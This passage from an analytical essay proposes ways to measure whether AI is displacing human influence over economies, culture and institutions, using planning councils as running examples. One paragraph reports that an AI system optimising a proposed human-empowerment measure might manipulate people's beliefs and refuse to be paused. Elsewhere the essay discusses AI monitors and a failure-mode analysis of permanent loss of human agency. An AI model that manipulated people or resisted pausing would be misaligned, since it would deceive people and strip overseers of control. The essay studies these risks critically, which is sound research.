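AI's share of GDP could stay small even while AI took over much of the judging, because AI is getting cheaper so fast. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year. If a council had AI assess ten times as many applications at a tenth of the price each, its spending would not change. Adjusting for quality, however, can overstate how much AI has replaced. At 2023 prices, AI's output in 2025 would have been worth $31 trillion, more than the entire US economy produced in 2023, though AI had not replaced that economy. Korinek and McKelvey warn that better benchmark scores may not translate into economic value. They also think prices may stop falling so fast once AI competes directly with human wages. If so, AI's share of GDP could rise suddenly, when substitution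 was already well under way.

Official figures are at an early stage. Arora (2026), who directs the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, promised in June that it would publish experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy within the year. The bureau has already combined activity scattered across industries into a single "satellite account" for the digital economy, which made up 10.0% of US GDP in 2022 (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026). In *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, the UK's Office for National Statistics describes how it is compiling something similar for AI.

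These national accounts will not necessarily show what Kulveit and colleagues want to know. According to Coyle and Poquiz's *Making AI Count*, the 2025 international rules for the accounts treat AI as a distinct asset. A presentation by Strassner at the International Monetary Fund places it in a subcategory of computer software. AI is therefore a kind of capital, and software that helps an officer think would appear on the same line as software that replaces her.

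Brookings, a US think tank, adds that free AI tools, and AI features added to existing products at no extra charge, do not show up as higher measured output. Korinek and McKelvey's method captures some of this use because it starts from electricity and chips. But researchers cannot tell from electricity consumption whether a chatbot is advising a pupil or a minister.

The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI would be a more direct indicator. The nearest figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of its own research Claude leads, but that covers tasks rather than decisions, and only at one unusual company. Compiling the figure for a whole economy would require a definition of a major decision. If a retailer's software chooses 999 suppliers while its directors decide on one merger, AI has made 99.9% of the major decisions if choosing a supplier counts as one, and none if only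 the merger does. The figure would also miss AI's influence when a director signs its recommendation unread, because the director would be counted as having decided.

Surveys of AI use are a poor substitute for direct evidence of displacement. EIG (2026), a US research organisation, notes that some workers do not know their software contains AI, and that firms that use AI may use it for very different shares of their work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, with small and mixed effects on the labour market. These findings limit how much displacement American firms can have caused so far, but provide little evidence about the few that use AI heavily.

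Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people. Payment records could supply the first figure if they identified AI agents, but they would count a shop's automatic milk order together with an agent's decision about where to invest a pension. The division of wealth is only indirect evidence of who makes decisions.

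### Indicators for culture and politics

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues would measure how much widely consumed material is created mainly by AI, how common and deep people's relationships with AI are, and how the spread of ideas changes. Some data exist on authorship, including estimates of the AI-written share of posts in certain Reddit communities and of text in new Wikipedia articles. But AI text is hard to identify. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft, that detection gets worse once someone paraphrases or lightly edits the text.

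Who wrote a text is also an unreliable guide to how much AI influenced its ideas. A resident who dictates her objections and has AI turn them into a letter has kept her judgement, while a columnist who asks a chatbot what to think and then types every word himself may not have. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also test how well models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies. Such tests show what AI could do to a culture, but researchers would still have to find out whether it had done so.

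One proposed indicator for politics is the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it. Anyone can measure the length of published laws, but laws were long and complicated before AI, and a law that hands power to software can be as short as "The authority may determine applications by automated means." AI might equally help legislators write simpler laws.

Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's role in courts, policy-making and security forces. Governments have reasons to keep its role in security forces secret, so the most dangerous of these uses may also have the worst data. Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how well elections and other democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. Gilens and Page's study of American policy proposals provides a baseline from before modern AI, and researchers could repeat it for the 2020s. But middle-income and rich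 Americans disagreed on only about 180 of those proposals, and researchers can't use the others to tell which group had more influence.

A single measure of human power would be more convenient than these indicators. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines one mathematically, so that an AI system could aim to increase it. By the paper's own account, such a system might manipulate people's beliefs and would sometimes refuse to let people pause it, so the measure could rise in ways people would object to. The measure also leaves out people's ability to affect how much power others have, which is a large part of politics.

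### Low influence now and permanent loss later

Even a perfect measure of people's influence today would not show whether they could regain it after losing it. The October 2026 failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore uses two quantities. H_agency, which runs from 0 to 1, describes how much effective influence people have at a given time. Q_agency is the probability that they avoid losing it permanently, given some hazardous process F, such as steadily handing decisions to AI:

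Q_agency = P(no permanent loss of agency | F)

The chance of permanent loss is 1 − Q_agency. Suppose one town gives its planning decisions to AI for five years but keeps trained officers and the right to end the contract. It might have an H of 0.2 and a Q_agency of 0.95. In a second town, officers still decide every case, but the council has stopped training replacements and the software supplier owns the records. It might have an H of 0.8 and a Q_agency of 0.4. The second town would look better in a survey of who makes decisions today, although its chance of permanent loss is much higher.

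These numbers are invented. The analysis gives none because there is no agreed scale for H. According to the analysis, neither a low H nor a low Q proves that a permanent loss has happened. A town that fails to take back its decisions for ten years may succeed in the eleventh.

The analysis recommends that researchers measure narrower quantities, such as how often people detect a dangerous development in time and how often they then intervene successfully. Suppose 80% of planning departments notice that their officers' judgement is weakening while they can still act. Half of those change how they use AI, and half of the departments that make the change restore the lost skills. Only 20% of all departments then recover, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. Recovery rates for single departments may also be too optimistic for a whole country, because a council can borrow skilled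 officers from its neighbours only if the neighbours still have some.

### Testing whole institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask researchers to evaluate institutions as well as AI models. They describe governing as a loop in which people send in demands, an institution turns these into decisions, and the institution explains the decisions so that people can respond. AI can break this loop even when each of its outputs is harmless. Suppose a council checks the identity of everyone who comments on a plan, but most residents have AI write their comments. If councillors still take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that someone cared enough to spend an evening writing it, they can misread public opinion even though nobody has cheated.

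The paper proposes simulating such situations before they occur. Researchers could measure how many AI-written comments it takes before a consultation stops being informative, how much the variety of opinion shrinks when most people use the same model, and whether a false belief becomes harder to correct the longer an assistant has agreed with it. The paper acknowledges that these simulations would need checking against real people, because simulated people inherit the biases of the model behind them. Digital twins already vary less than the people they imitate, so a simulated town might start with too little disagreement to show how much AI removes.

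Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also want continuous monitoring of AI that institutions already use. Public bodies would record what information the AI relied on, which version of the model they used and how uncertain its output was. Officials should be able to change an input and see whether the output changes, because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Records of how long institutions take to find and correct AI errors could help settle whether societies will adapt to AI without intervention. The paper argues that AI may weaken the institutions that would have to do the adapting. If it does, this time should increase as institutions rely more on AI, but if societies adapt well, it should decrease with experience.

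### How often do people overrule AI, and are they right?

Suppose three planning departments each decide 1,000 applications on a question with a clear right answer, such as whether an extension breaks a height limit.

| Department | Wrong AI recommendations | Times officers overruled AI | Rightly | Wrongly | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
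| C | 20 | 200 | 18 | 182 | 184 |

Departments A and B both have an override rate of 2%. In A, officers catch 18 of the AI's 20 mistakes and add 2 of their own. In B, they catch 10 of 100 and add 10, so the department makes as many wrong decisions as the AI would have made alone. C's officers look the most independent, but they make about nine times as many wrong decisions as the AI would have. So a low override rate can occur with excellent checking or almost none, and a high rate doesn't prove good judgement. For the same reason, we can't conclude much from the tiny share of agents' decisions that Anthropic's monitor blocked unless we know how many it should have blocked.

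An auditor can tell A from B by rechecking recommendations that officers accepted. Each department accepted 980, of which 2 were wrong in A and 90 in B. A random sample of 100 would contain about nine mistakes in B and usually none in A. A manager could also plant a few wrong recommendations, count how many the officers catch, and withdraw the rest before they affect any applicant. Officers who know that errors are being planted will probably look harder, so the test may make their usual checking seem better than it is.

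Many important decisions have no agreed right answer. Researchers could study these by giving two groups of planning officers the same past application to build on a field, but with opposite AI recommendations. If each group mostly follows the recommendation it received, the software is in effect deciding, whereas if both groups mostly reach the same decision, the officers are deciding for themselves.

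### Can the team still do the work without AI?

A department could switch off its AI for a week and compare the results with its work before AI and with the work of a similar department that never adopted it. It should measure speed and quality separately, because officers who take twice as long but decide equally well have kept their judgement, while those who keep up the pace but approve extensions they would once have refused have not. The colonoscopy studies made similar comparisons with individual doctors, and the Polish one shows how a change in workload can spoil the comparison.

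Staff numbers matter as well as skill. Suppose a department has gone from 20 officers to 4, each of whom can assess 10 applications a week unaided. If 200 applications arrive each week, the department can assess only 40 of them, however skilled the four officers are. The drill should also report recent recruits' results separately, so that veterans' results do not mask them.

### Do outcomes change when people's preferences do?

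The test that comes closest to measuring human influence would use sudden shifts in public opinion, for instance after a flood turns several towns against building near a river. Researchers could compare how much plans then change in councils that rely heavily on AI and in councils that do not. The shift must have a cause other than AI, because AI can itself shape what residents want.

Researchers can test the software more directly by running each case twice, once with residents' actual comments and once with the balance of opinion reversed. If the recommendation never changes, residents' comments have no influence. If it always follows the side that sends more comments, anyone who can generate thousands of them can control the outcome.

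A case from Taiwan counts against any claim that AI in public decisions must reduce people's influence. In 2024, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount, 447 randomly selected citizens met in 44 online rooms to discuss adverts that used fake videos of public figures. An AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens wanted to make platforms liable for such videos and to require labels on unsigned adverts. A law passed with support from several parties, and adverts impersonating public figures fell by 94% within a year. But this is one law on a subject where most voters probably agreed, and parliament might have passed something similar without the assembly.

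Courts need a different version of the test, because a verdict should change when the evidence changes or elected legislators change the law, not when public opinion shifts.

### Do organisations pay for substitutes or for augmentation?

Premise 3 concerns incentives, so total spending on AI is weak evidence for or against it. Tender documents are more useful because they show whether a council wants software to recommend decisions or to find the relevant evidence. How the council uses the time saved also matters. If AI frees 1,000 hours and officers spend 600 of them visiting sites and talking to neighbours, the council is using AI to augment their work. If the council cuts posts and gives the remaining officers less time per case, it is moving towards using AI as a substitute.

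Anthropic's figures on the shares of Claude conversations that count as automation or augmentation are a start, but they only show how people use the tool and don't explain why an organisation bought it. A hospital that keeps a radiologist only because the law requires one is also not evidence that the market favours augmentation. The best evidence for premise 3 would be organisations that removed people even though people and AI together made better decisions than AI alone, since decision quality could not explain the choice.

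### Predictions for each premise

| Premise | A result that would support it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Institutions serve people partly because they need human judgement | Agencies that replace most of their officials with AI respond less to complaints and elections than similar agencies that do not | They respond just as much, because voters and courts still hold them to account |
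| 2. AI substitutes become good enough and cheap enough to compete | AI alone matches people working with AI, at lower cost, on decisions whose results become known later | People go on improving such decisions by more than they cost, even as models get better |
| 3. Ordinary incentives favour substitutes | Organisations remove people from decisions where augmentation had produced better results | Organisations keep paying for augmentation where no law requires it and errors cost them little |
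| 4. People lose capacity and leverage as substitutes spread | Teams that rely on AI decide worse without it, and outcomes follow residents' wishes less closely | Teams decide as well without AI, including recent recruits, and outcomes still follow residents' wishes |
| 5. The loss is hard to reverse | Organisations that try to take work back from AI fail, or need many years | Many organisations do so within a year or two at moderate cost |

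A single result would rarely settle whether a premise is true. One council might take back its planning work in a year because it could hire officers from elsewhere, but the next council to try might find no officers left to hire.

### What no near-term observation can test

Nobody can yet observe how institutions behave once they hardly need people. Every test in the next few years will take place in a society that still depends on human taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That dependence might be why a heavily automated council stays responsive, so good results now could come from conditions that later disappear.

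Researchers also cannot run a controlled experiment on how the economy, culture and the state affect one another, because there is only one world economy. Comparing countries helps, but countries trade with each other and use the same AI models. Nor can researchers test whether displacement is permanent, since even a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible. They also cannot determine by measurement whether displacement would be bad if people still got everything they wanted, because that is a question about values.

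These limits make the argument hard to refute, because its proponents can answer any reassuring result by saying that it is too early. Wages can rise before they collapse, as they do in the model, and a profession can still have skilled veterans after it stops training juniors. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question the thresholds beyond which people critically lose influence. Proponents could make the argument easier to test by committing to a threshold in advance. For example, they might predict that councils in which AI recommends nine out of ten decisions will become measurably less responsive to elections within five years.
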